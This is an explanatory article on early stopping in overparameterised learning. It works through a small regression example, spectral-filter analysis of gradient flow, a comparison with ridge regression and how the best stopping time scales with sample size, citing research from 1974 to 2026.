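# Early stopping in overparameterised learning: when halting before convergence improves generalisation

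## Overfitting, training time and early stopping

Early stopping is a machine-learning technique in which training ends before a model's error on the training data has finished falling, so that the model makes smaller errors on new data. It applies to any method that improves a model in many small steps. It is meant to limit overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidents of its training examples and so predicts worse on other data. Most major machine-learning libraries include some version of it, as Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues note in *EarlyStopping* (2025). Many modern neural networks have enough free parameters to fit their training data exactly, including its mistakes, and the length of training can determine how many of those mistakes carry over into their predictions.

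### A regression problem with two examples

A grower wants to predict the yield of a plot from the firm that supplied the seed. This is a regression problem, meaning that the thing to predict is a number. The model is linear and has three adjustable weights. One of them, $w_0$, applies to every plot. The other two apply only to plots with seed from supplier A or from supplier B, and they enter with a factor of 0.2:

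$$f_A = w_0 + 0.2\,w_A, \qquad f_B = w_0 + 0.2\,w_B.$$

The true average yield is 1 tonne with either supplier's seed, and the weather adds or subtracts 0.3 tonnes with equal probability. The harvests are the labels, and the weather's effect on them is label noise, the part of a label that can't be predicted from the input (here, the supplier's name). The grower has two harvests to learn from, 1.3 tonnes with seed A and 0.7 tonnes with seed B.

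Training error is the average squared gap between predictions and labels on those two plots. Test error is the expected squared gap on a new plot from the same source, with either supplier equally likely and fresh weather. No predictor can bring test error below 0.09, the variance of the weather, and a model's excess risk is its test error minus this minimum. The model has three weights and only two training examples, so it is overparameterised, meaning it has enough free parameters to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Such an exact fit is called interpolation. Here an interpolating model predicts 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, but the difference comes from one season's weather rather than the seed.

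Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. If the steps become infinitely small, the path turns into a smooth curve called gradient flow, and training time $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the exact solution of this flow for linear regression and a bound on how far gradient descent strays from it, so that results for one carry over to the other when the steps are small. For the grower (taking half the training error as the quantity to minimise, the usual convention) the solution is

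$$f_A(t) = (1-e^{-1.02t}) + 0.3\,(1-e^{-0.02t}),$$
$$f_B(t) = (1-e^{-1.02t}) - 0.3\,(1-e^{-0.02t}).$$

The first bracket is the model's progress on the average of the two harvests, and the second is its progress on the difference between them. The average goes about fifty times faster. Both examples contribute to the gradient of the shared weight, while the difference acts only through the features of size 0.2. (Factors of the form $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ are spectral filters, and they are the core of the linear theory.)

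| Time $t$ | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.090 | 1.090 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.633 | 0.216 | 0.220 |
| 4.4 | 1.014 | 0.963 | 0.076 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 1.099 | 0.901 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1.259 | 0.741 | 0.002 | 0.157 |
| ∞ | 1.300 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.180 |

This small example shows the classical pattern. Training error falls to zero. Test error also falls at first, reaches its minimum near $t = 4.4$, and then rises to twice that minimum as the model slowly fits the noise.

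### The stopping window

If the grower accepts a test error up to 0.01 above the floor, training can stop at any time between about 2.3 and 20.3, rather than at exactly 4.4. This range is the stopping window, which is the set of training times at which test error stays within a stated tolerance of the floor. The window depends on the tolerance, and at 0.0005 there would be none, because test error never gets that close to the floor.

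The window's start, its end and the excess risk from training past it can change independently. The start depends on how fast the model fits the average yield. The end depends on how fast it fits the difference between the plots and how much of that difference the tolerance allows. If the supplier features had size 0.1 instead of 0.2, the start would stay near 2.3 and the end would move to about 81. The final excess risk would still be 0.09, since the model would still end up predicting 1.3 and 0.7. Milder weather delays the end and lowers the final excess risk. With swings of 0.15 tonnes, the window ends near 55 and the final excess risk is only 0.0225. With swings of 0.1 or less, the window has no end. Once it starts, the excess risk stays within the tolerance however long training continues.

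The width of the window also depends on where the noise falls. If both plots had had good weather and yielded 1.3 tonnes, the noise would be in the average, which the model fits quickly. Test error would then be within tolerance only for training times from about 1.2 to 1.8, although the final excess risk would again be 0.09. Early stopping has little margin for error in that case, because the model fits signal and noise at the same speed.

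The same separation appears in far larger models. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) finds that when the amount of data is proportional to the size of a wide two-layer network, useful features can appear at a time that does not depend on the network's width, while overfitting begins later, at a time that grows with the width. In some models, test error falls, rises and then falls again, so a single run can have more than one window for early stopping.

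### Oracle times, data-chosen times and saving compute

The oracle stopping time is the time that minimises the true test error. The grower cannot compute it without knowing the true yield. It also varies with the weather within the same problem. It was 4.4 when the weather split between the plots, and it would have been about 1.4 with two good harvests. Ziebell and colleagues describe the difficulty in general terms. Averaged over draws of the noise, the risk after a given number of steps is typically the sum of a squared bias, which usually shrinks with further training, and a stochastic error, which grows. The step that minimises this sum depends on the unknown truth because the bias does.

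Theoretical work nevertheless uses oracle times, and *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) describes such rules as common in the statistical analysis of early stopping. A theorem of this kind shows that the training path passes through a good model, but practitioners must still find that model from data, most often by monitoring the error on a held-out validation set. The stopping time they choose is subject to the validation set's sampling error, and the held-out examples are no longer available for training. The theorem's guarantee does not cover any extra error from stopping at the chosen time rather than the oracle time.

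People also stop training early to save computation, which is a separate aim from preventing overfitting even when the same rule serves both. If test error has flattened out and will never rise, there is no statistical reason to stop, but there may be a financial one. Conversely, training to the end, storing the model at intervals and keeping the best stored copy protects against overfitting but saves no computation. In an illustration by Ziebell and colleagues with an easily learned signal, this approach uses more than 75% of the computation on selecting the model. In practice the two aims interact. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that when people stop early to avoid running every pass through the data, the validation measure still determines which version of the model they keep.

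### Where the idea came from

Applied mathematicians used early stopping before neural-network researchers did. Ali and colleagues trace it to Strand's 1974 work on inverse problems, which involve recovering a signal from indirect, noisy measurements. An iterative solver for these problems amplifies the noise if it runs too long.

The usual starting point for neural networks is Morgan and Bourlard (1989), *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*. They trained networks of different sizes on 64 noisy points in 16 classes and tested them on a second noisy copy of the same points. In the less noisy version of the task, their largest network, with 128 hidden units, had a training accuracy of 47.2% and a test accuracy of 40.5% after 5,000 iterations. After 10,000 iterations, its training accuracy had risen to 91.1% and its test accuracy had fallen to 28.1%. A network with 8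 hidden units lost only about one percentage point of test accuracy between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations.

Morgan and Bourlard also trained networks to recognise speech sounds, stopping when accuracy on independent data no longer improved. Under that rule, a network with ten times as many weights as the best one was only 3.1 percentage points worse. They concluded that monitoring performance on independent data makes the choice of network size much less critical. They still expected heavily oversized networks to have lower peak performance than small ones. In their less noisy simulation, however, the best score came from a network with five weights for every number in the training inputs.

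Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, showed that on a quadratic error surface, stopping after a number of small steps gives nearly the same weights as training to the end with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty's strength corresponds to one divided by the training time, so the model's effective number of parameters grows during training even though the actual number is fixed. Bishop called early stopping "largely ad-hoc" because the result depends on the random starting weights and the details of the algorithm, and he recommended explicit penalties for most applications.

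### The random-label experiment

Two decades later, an experiment made training time more than a practical safeguard. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without explicit regularisation, the network correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings, the network still reached 100% on the training set but scored 9.78% on the test set, about chance level. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, and networks could even fit random labels on images of pure noise.

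Classical learning theory explained good generalisation by the limits of the model class, the set of all functions a model can represent. If the class cannot fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theory bounds the gap between training and test error for all models in the class at once, and that this bound becomes vacuous for classes as large as those of modern networks. The two CIFAR-10 runs show why, since the same model class contains both the network that scores 85.75% and the one that scores 9.78%.

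The runs differed only in their data and, as a result, in the path that training took, so training time may be part of the explanation. By any given point in training, gradient descent has reached far fewer functions than the weights could express. If it reaches the functions that capture shared patterns early, limiting training time can limit overfitting even when the model is too large for its size to do so.

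In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as it fitted the rest. However, they noted that limited training time cannot fully explain why overparameterised networks generalise, since networks do not need substantially longer to fit pure noise. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, they saw no benefit from stopping early. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, an unregularised network reached 63.16% test accuracy during training but ended at 59.80%. They called this gain only potential, because choosing the stopping time on the test set turns it into a validation set, and an unbiased estimate would need another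 set of unused images.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared how long a convolutional network takes to learn true labels and to memorise random ones. They trained it on growing portions of CIFAR-10 and counted the passes through the data it needed to reach 95% training accuracy. Extrapolated to very large training sets, the count is about 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. This ratio of about 3.4 is much smaller than the grower's factor of fifty. Because it compares separate runs, it is only a rough guide to what happens when good and bad labels share a training set.

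It is less clear how memorisation time depends on sample size. Arpit and colleagues found that fitting noise took more passes as the training set grew, whereas Attri and Guth found that it took fewer. The number of weight updates per pass may be part of the explanation. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the size of the training set, larger sets of random-pixel images no longer took fewer passes to fit.

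The expected order of learning, with useful structure before harmful detail, does not always matter. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) gave random labels to a fifth of their training images, and their larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy only after fitting all of those labels. So neither noisy labels nor surplus parameters are enough to make early stopping worthwhile. The next question is which properties of the data, model and training procedure make gradient descent learn in the expected order.

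## Why stopping filters out noise in linear regression

In linear regression, gradient flow learns each direction in the data at a speed that depends only on the training inputs. Stopping early works well when the signal lies in fast directions and most of the noise lies in slow ones. Because the training path has an exact solution, we can calculate how much stopping helps, when it fails and how it compares with an explicit penalty on the weights.

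### The path along one direction

The training inputs form a matrix $X$ with one row for each of the $n$ examples and one column per feature. The labels are $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ holds the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The matrix $X^\top X/n$ describes how the features vary together. Its eigenvectors are combinations of features that are uncorrelated in the training data, and each one's eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the average squared size of the inputs along it. In the grower's data, the eigenvectors were the average of the two plots, with $\lambda = 1.02$, and the difference between them, with $\lambda = 0.02$.

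Gradient flow on half the mean squared training error, starting from zero, follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}X^\top (y - Xw), \qquad w(0) = 0.$$

This equation couples all the weights, but it splits into separate equations along the eigenvectors. From here on, let $w$ and $\beta$ stand for the model's weight and the true weight along a single eigenvector, and let $\hat w$ be the weight that fits the training labels best. Then

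$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(\hat w - w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(t) = (1-e^{-\lambda t})\,\hat w.$$

The factor $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ is the spectral filter. By time $t$, the model has almost finished fitting directions with $\lambda$ far above $1/t$, but has covered only about $\lambda t$ of the distance in directions with $\lambda$ far below $1/t$. If there are more weights than examples, some directions have $\lambda = 0$, and the weights along them stay at zero.

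The best-fitting weight $\hat w$ is itself wrong, because the labels contain noise. Its error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$, which is large when $\lambda$ is small, since inputs that barely vary say little about their weight. At time $t$ the model's error is therefore

$$w(t) - \beta = -e^{-\lambda t}\beta + (1-e^{-\lambda t})(\hat w - \beta).$$

Squaring this, averaging over the noise and multiplying by $\lambda$ (which turns an error in the weight into an error in the predictions) gives the contribution of one direction to the risk:

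$$R_\lambda(t) = \lambda\beta^2 e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2.$$

The sum over all directions is the in-sample risk, which is the excess risk when the test inputs are the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels. Ali and colleagues also derive this formula.

The $\beta^2$ term is the squared bias, which measures the signal the model has not yet learned and falls from $\lambda\beta^2$ to zero. The $\sigma^2$ term is the variance, which measures the noise the model has fitted and rises from zero to $\sigma^2/n$. This upper limit is the same in every direction because a small eigenvalue makes the fitted weight noisier but also reduces the weight's effect on the predictions, and the two effects cancel. The eigenvalue therefore determines when noise enters the predictions, but not the final amount. A model that interpolates $n$ labels has fitted $n$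 directions, so its in-sample excess risk is $\sigma^2$ regardless of the eigenvalues.

Setting the derivative of $R_\lambda$ to zero gives the best stopping time for one direction alone:

$$t^*_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \frac{n\lambda\beta^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The best stopping time for a direction with no signal is zero. Early stopping has to use one time for all directions, so how well it works depends on how widely their fitting speeds differ under gradient descent.

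### One signal direction and 99 noise directions

Suppose there are 100 training examples and the noise variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. One direction carries the whole signal, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. The other 99 have $\lambda = 0.01$ and no signal. The model can fit all 100 labels exactly, and its in-sample excess risk is

$$R(t) = e^{-2t} + 0.005\,(1-e^{-t})^2 + 0.495\,(1-e^{-0.01t})^2.$$

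| Time $t$ | Squared bias | Variance, signal direction | Variance, 99 noise directions | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0183 | 0.0037 | 0.0002 | 0.0222 |
| 4.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0048 | 0.0008 | 0.0059 |
| 5 | <0.0001 | 0.0049 | 0.0012 | 0.0062 |
| 20 | <0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0163 | 0.0213 |
| 100 | <0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.1978 | 0.2028 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.4950 | 0.5000 |

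The risk is lowest at about $t = 4.1$, when the filter has let through 98% of the signal direction but only 4% of each noise direction. Most of the remaining risk comes from noise in the signal direction, which early stopping can hardly remove without also losing signal. Training to convergence makes the excess risk about 85 times as large.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the stopping window runs from about $t = 2.6$ to $t = 10.6$. As in the grower's problem, slower noise directions would delay its end without changing the final excess risk. (The calculation holds $n$ fixed. More examples reduce the variance terms and move the best time later.)

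### What the argument needs

Early stopping can separate signal from noise only if they lie in directions with different eigenvalues. Suppose all 100 eigenvalues equal 1, with the signal still in one direction. The best stopping time is then about 1.1, and the excess risk is 0.333. This is lower than the 0.5 at convergence only because stopping shrinks the whole estimate by a third, signal and noise alike.

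Stopping works less well when the signal lies in a slow direction. Suppose the signal is in one of the directions with $\lambda = 0.01$, with weight $\beta = 10$ so that it contributes as much to the labels as before. At $t = 4.1$, the excess risk is 0.93 because the model has learned almost none of the signal. The best stopping time is about 111, when the excess risk is 0.336. By then the model has fitted 67% of the signal, but also 67% of the noise in each of the other 98 slow directions. If the weight were still 1, the signal would contribute so little to the labels that the best model would be almost the same as the untrained one.

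Early stopping also needs enough noise to be worthwhile. For any $\sigma^2$ above zero, the in-sample risk rises at the very end of training, because the variance in the slowest direction is still growing after the bias has practically gone. However, this rise cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, so if $\sigma^2$ is below the tolerance, the window of acceptable stopping times has no end.

This analysis applies only to the training inputs. New inputs can have a different mix of directions, and the risk on them of a model that fits the training noise exactly can be much lower or higher than $\sigma^2$. The filter stays the same, but the risk is no longer a simple sum over directions.

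### Ridge regression

Ridge regression, the standard explicit alternative to early stopping, applies weight decay to linear regression. It adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared training error. (Many papers write this penalty as $\lambda$, the symbol used here for eigenvalues.) Its solution is also a filter on the same directions:

$$\text{ridge: } \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}, \qquad \text{gradient flow: } 1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

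Both filters favour large eigenvalues, and with $\alpha = 1/t$ they look alike. Friedman and Popescu noticed in simulations that the two methods follow similar paths. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) point out that Friedman and Popescu offered no theoretical explanation, and supply one for kernel regression by proving error bounds of the same form for both methods.

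Ali and colleagues prove that the in-sample risk of gradient flow at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with $\alpha = 1/t$, for every $t$ and every true signal. They assume that the labels are linear in the features plus uncorrelated noise of equal variance, and that training starts from zero, but they place no condition on the features.

The proof takes one direction at a time. With $x = \lambda t$, gradient flow leaves a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the signal unlearned, and ridge leaves $1/(1+x)$. Gradient flow lets through a fraction $1-e^{-x}$ of the noise, and ridge lets through $x/(1+x)$. For all $x \ge 0$,

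$$e^{-x} \le \frac{1}{1+x}, \qquad 1-e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

So in each direction, gradient flow has no more bias than the matching ridge model, and its variance is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. Summing these bounds over all directions gives the theorem.

The same bound has been proved for new inputs only on average over signals drawn with no preferred direction. Ali and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether it held for each signal. It is only an upper bound, so it does not determine how much better early stopping can be than ridge regression.

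To see where the two methods differ, it helps to write early stopping as a penalty. Gradient flow stopped at time $t$ gives exactly the weights that a ridge-like method would give if its penalty varied by direction:

$$\alpha_t(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda t}-1}.$$

When $\lambda t$ is small, the penalty is close to $1/t$, which is the link to weight decay that Bishop described. The penalty is much weaker for larger eigenvalues. At the best stopping time in the 100-direction example, it is 0.017 in the signal direction and about 14 times larger, 0.239, in the noise directions, whereas ridge must use the same penalty in both.

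### Tuning both methods

Comparing the methods at $\alpha = 1/t$ can be unfair, since their best settings may differ. The table below compares them with each at its own best setting. All rows use one eigenvalue of 1 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01, with $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ as before.

| Where the signal lies | Best early stopping | Best ridge | Training to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast direction only ($\beta = 1$) | 0.0059 | 0.0159 | 0.5 |
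| One slow direction only ($\beta = 10$) | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.5 |
| Every direction ($\beta = 1$ in each) | 0.33500 | 0.33498 | 0.5 |

When the signal lies in the fast direction, the best ridge model has 2.7 times the excess risk of the best stopped model. At its best penalty, about 0.083, ridge keeps 92% of the signal direction and 11% of each noise direction, while gradient flow stopped at its best time keeps 98% and 4%. When the true weights are equal in every direction, ridge has the lower excess risk, by less than 0.01%.

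The last row follows from a general rule. If a filter lets through a fraction $f$ of one direction, that direction contributes $\lambda\beta^2(1-f)^2 + (\sigma^2/n)f^2$ to the risk, which is smallest at

$$f^* = \frac{\lambda\beta^2}{\lambda\beta^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

If $\beta^2$ has the same value $c$ in every direction, the optimal filter factor becomes $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^*)$ with $\alpha^* = \sigma^2/(nc)$. This is the ridge filter with penalty $\alpha^*$, so the same penalty is best in every direction. Gradient flow would need a different stopping time for each eigenvalue to match it.

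Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, prove a version of this for new inputs. They treat the true weights as random, with mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. Under that assumption, except in degenerate cases such as data whose positive eigenvalues are all equal, unpenalised gradient descent has a strictly higher average risk than the best ridge model at every stopping time. But Ali and colleagues show, under the same assumption, that the best stopped model has at most 1.22 times the risk of the best ridge model. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 uncorrelated features, the ratio was 1.0036.

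For a fixed signal, early stopping can have a much larger advantage over ridge regression. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) largely settles the question that Ali and colleagues left open. It shows that for each problem in a broad class, and for every ridge penalty, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk on new inputs within a constant factor of ridge's. The constant depends on how heavy-tailed the features are and on a cap on the signal-to-noise ratio. It can be larger than 1.69, but it does not grow with the number of examples or features. The proof needs stronger assumptions than the in-sample result. After rescaling, the features must be independent along the eigenvectors and have light tails. The proof also treats the signs of the true weights as random, which the researchers regard as a technical convenience.

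No such guarantee holds in the other direction. Wu and colleagues study problems in which the $i$-th eigenvalue falls like $i^{-a}$ and a larger $r$ means the signal is more concentrated in the large-eigenvalue directions. The excess risk of well-stopped gradient descent shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$, the best possible rate for the class. Ridge matches this rate up to $r = 1$, but for larger $r$ it can do no better than $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$ on some problems. With $a = r = 2$, the rates are $n^{-8/9}$ for gradient descent and $n^{-4/5}$ for ridge. Ignoring constants, ridge's excess risk would be about 3.4 times as large at a million examples.

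Ridge leaves a fraction of roughly $\alpha/\lambda$ of a strong direction unlearned, so it needs a very small penalty to learn that direction almost completely, and a penalty that small lets in noise in other directions. Gradient flow leaves a fraction $e^{-\lambda t}$ unlearned, which is tiny well before the slow directions have moved far.

The two papers can sound contradictory, since one concludes that gradient descent dominates ridge and the other that optimal ridge beats early stopping. They measure different things. Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors and consider one problem at a time, while Stark and Steinberger compare exact risks averaged over signals with no preferred direction. Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if, for example, the signal lies along the leading eigenvector. Someone who expects the signal to be concentrated in the strongest directions therefore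 has reason to prefer early stopping. If the signal could be anywhere, ridge is slightly better. (Ridge also wins in some cases of the noisy-classification model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.)

### Using a penalty and stopping together

Gradient descent can also minimise the ridge objective itself. Stark and Steinberger show that if the penalty is at least $\alpha^*$ and the steps are small enough, the average risk falls at every iteration, so stopping early only makes the model worse. In 1,000 simulated runs with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the error of unpenalised gradient descent fell and then rose during training, while the error with the best penalty kept falling towards that of optimal ridge.

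With a penalty $\alpha$, the filter rises during training towards $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$. By the formula for $f^*$, this limit is at most the ideal value $f^*$ when $\alpha \ge \alpha^*$, so the filter keeps getting closer to the ideal without passing it. The variance grows throughout, but the bias falls faster, so stopping early doesn't help. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) independently found in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* that a large enough penalty removes the benefit of stopping, including when the step size changes during training.

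This replaces one tuning problem with another, because $\alpha^*$ depends on the unknown noise variance and signal strength. Stark and Steinberger give estimators for both that take about as much computation as a single ridge solution. Gradient descent still takes less computation than solving for the ridge weights directly if it needs fewer than $\min(n, p)$ iterations, where $p$ is the number of features, because each iteration takes on the order of $np$ operations and a direct solution takes about $np\min(n, p)$.

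### Where no stopping time works well

Early stopping can generalise poorly even when the whole signal lies in the strongest direction. Wu and colleagues construct a problem in which that direction has eigenvalue $n^{-0.9}$, and at least $n^2 - 1$ other directions have much smaller, equal eigenvalues that add up to about 1. Whatever the stopping time, the excess risk of gradient descent shrinks no faster than $n^{-0.2}$. At that rate, a thousand times more data would cut the excess risk only by a factor of four. On the same problem, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once achieves a rate of $(\log n)/n$.

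The result holds even when the labels contain no noise. With so many weak features, each training example has a combination of them that other examples barely share, and gradient descent fits part of the example's label through that combination instead of through the shared direction. This affects the shared direction like a ridge penalty of about $1/n$ that no amount of training removes. Because the direction's eigenvalue is $n^{-0.9}$, the penalty leaves a fraction of about $n^{-0.1}$ of the signal unlearned, and squaring that gives the $n^{-0.2}$. Without noise, the in-sample formula predicts that the risk falls to zero, so it does not capture this effect.

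Wu and colleagues also show that this cannot happen when the eigenvalues fall quickly and without large gaps, as in the power-law problems above. For those problems, well-stopped gradient descent is within a constant factor of the single-pass method. Their analysis relies on exact formulas for the trained weights, which are not generally available for other losses, such as the logistic loss.

### When the signal is visible only for a while

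Early stopping can separate signal from noise, and it can also shrink a noisy estimate, which helps even if nothing is separated. Excess risk measures the combined effect. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, study the separation alone by asking when the signal's direction can be recovered from the trained weights.

Coeurdoux and colleagues use a linear model with as many outputs as inputs, so its weights form a square matrix, which starts with random values. The true matrix contains a single pattern of strength $\theta$ along a direction $v$, and the labels are noisy. They add the trained weight matrix to its transpose and follow the eigenvalues of the sum. Noise alone produces a continuous band of eigenvalues. When the pattern is strong enough relative to the noise, one eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector points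 partly along $v$. If that eigenvalue returns to the band, this method can no longer recover $v$.

In the main example, half of the data directions have eigenvalue 1 and half have eigenvalue 0.01, the same two speeds as in the 100-direction example. The strength needed for detection first falls, as the fast directions reveal the pattern, and then rises as the slow directions fit noise. The rise comes from the noise variance of the fitted weights, $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$, which ends up 100 times larger in slow directions than in fast ones. This difference cancels in the predictions but not in the weights.

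A weak pattern never becomes detectable, a strong one stays detectable once it has appeared, and one of intermediate strength is detectable only for a limited time. In a simulation with $\theta = 6$, the separate eigenvalue appeared partway through training and later merged into the band. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that these three cases are the only possibilities, and their numerical results agree, but they have no general proof.

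If all the data eigenvalues are equal, the strength needed for detection only falls during training, so a pattern that becomes detectable stays detectable. This fits the earlier example with equal eigenvalues, where stopping reduced the risk only by shrinking the estimate. Detection is also harder with less data. The weakest pattern detectable at any point in training has a strength of about 1.7 when there are as many examples as inputs, and about 41 when there are a hundredth as many.

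In every case that Coeurdoux and colleagues computed, the separate eigenvector matched $v$ best at some point inside the limited period. They have not derived the test error from this match, so the period is not a stopping window with a stated tolerance. However, the period does not depend on there being exactly two speeds. When they drew the data eigenvalues from a continuous power law between 0.1 and 5, patterns of strength 2 and 3 appeared and then vanished, while one of strength 10 remained.

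They also trained two nonlinear models on the same task. In a two-layer network, a separate eigenvalue appeared in both layers at the same time and later disappeared from both. In a small attention model, only one of the three weight matrices behaved this way. Another matrix had separate eigenvalues whose eigenvectors were orthogonal to $v$, so a separate eigenvalue is not by itself evidence that a model has learned the signal.

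## How the best stopping time depends on sample size in regression

The calculations so far held the number of training examples, $n$, fixed. How the best stopping time changes with $n$ depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, which directions carry the signal and where the noise comes from. Under different assumptions, the best time grows like a power of $n$, grows like $\log n$ or does not depend on $n$.

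### The 100-direction example with ten times the data

In the earlier example, one direction with $\lambda = 1$ carried the whole signal, 99 directions with $\lambda = 0.01$ carried only noise, and the noise variance was 0.5. Now suppose there are 1,000 examples and 999 noise directions with $\lambda = 0.001$. The in-sample excess risk becomes

$$R(t) = e^{-2t} + 0.0005\,(1-e^{-t})^2 + 0.4995\,(1-e^{-0.001t})^2.$$

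The excess risk is below 0.02 from about $t = 2$ to $t = 19$ with 100 examples, and from about $t = 2$ to $t = 220$ with 1,000. As before, slower noise directions delay the end of this range but barely change its start. The best stopping time increases only from 4.1 to 6.2, roughly in line with the logarithm of $n$.

The much longer window depends on the assumption that the noise eigenvalues shrink as $1/n$. The last two rows of this table show that extra data alone would not produce it.

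| Examples | Noise directions | Best time | Lowest excess risk | Excess risk below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 4.1 | 0.0059 | 2 to 19 |
| 1,000 | 999 with $\lambda = 0.001$ | 6.2 | 0.0005 | 2 to 220 |
| 1,000 | 999 with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 4.2 | 0.0016 | 2 to 22 |
| 1,000 | 99 with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 5.3 | 0.0007 | 2 to 99 |

The assumption is reasonable when the inputs have a huge number of weak features whose total variance is fixed. Each example then has a combination of weak features that the others barely share, as in the problem that Wu and colleagues construct. Only one of the $n$ examples has a large component along the direction matching that combination, so the average squared component is proportional to $1/n$. In the third row, by contrast, the total variance of the weak features has grown tenfold. In the fourth, the model has only 100 directions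 for 1,000 examples and can no longer interpolate.

Other spectra need not follow the $1/n$ pattern exactly. For gradient flow with power-law eigenvalues, *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) gives a "bulk" stopping scale of $n/\tau_1(n)$, where $\tau_1(n)$ can change with $n$. It leaves deriving stopping rules to future work.

### Kernel regression

The example's eigenvalues were chosen by hand. In kernel regression they come from a kernel, a fixed function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The model predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x_i, x)$. This is linear regression on a fixed list of features, possibly an infinite one, so the filter $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ still applies. The eigenvalues are now those of the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)/n$. (Whether the best time is finite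 at all can depend on the kernel, as it does in the noisy-classification model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.)

A standard example for inputs between 0 and 1 is the first-order Sobolev kernel, $k(x,x') = \min(x,x')$. Its eigen-directions are sine waves, and for evenly spread inputs the $j$-th eigenvalue is about $1/(\pi^2(j-\tfrac12)^2)$. Gradient flow therefore learns low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones. With finite total weight, this kernel can represent functions that start at zero and have a finite mean squared slope.

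The best stopping time in problems of this kind depends on two exponents. The exponent $a$ measures eigenvalue decay, with $\lambda_j \approx j^{-a}$, and equals 2 for the Sobolev kernel above. The exponent $r$ measures target smoothness and comes from Wu and colleagues' power-law problems, where the target's component along direction $j$ is $\lambda_j^r g_j$ and the squares of the $g_j$ add up to at most 1. When $r = 1/2$, the kernel can represent the target with finite total weight.

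About $t^{1/a}$ directions have $\lambda_j > 1/t$, and by time $t$ each of them has added noise variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, so

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t^{1/a}.$$

The squared bias is at most the largest value that $\lambda^{2r}e^{-2\lambda t}$ can take. This occurs at $\lambda = r/t$, which gives

$$\text{squared bias} \le \left(\frac{r}{e\,t}\right)^{2r}.$$

Setting the two equal and dropping constants gives the best time, along with the same rate for the excess risk that Wu and colleagues prove:

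$$t^* \approx \left(\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{a/(1+2ar)}, \qquad R(t^*) \approx \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{2ar/(1+2ar)}.$$

For the Sobolev kernel with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give these orders of magnitude:

| Target smoothness | Growth of best time | Time and risk, $n = 1{,}000$ | Time and risk, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1/2$ | $n^{2/3}$ | 100 and 0.01 | 10,000 and 0.0001 |
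| $r = 1$ | $n^{2/5}$ | 16 and 0.004 | 250 and 0.000016 |
| $r = 2$ | $n^{2/9}$ | 5 and 0.002 | 22 and 0.000005 |

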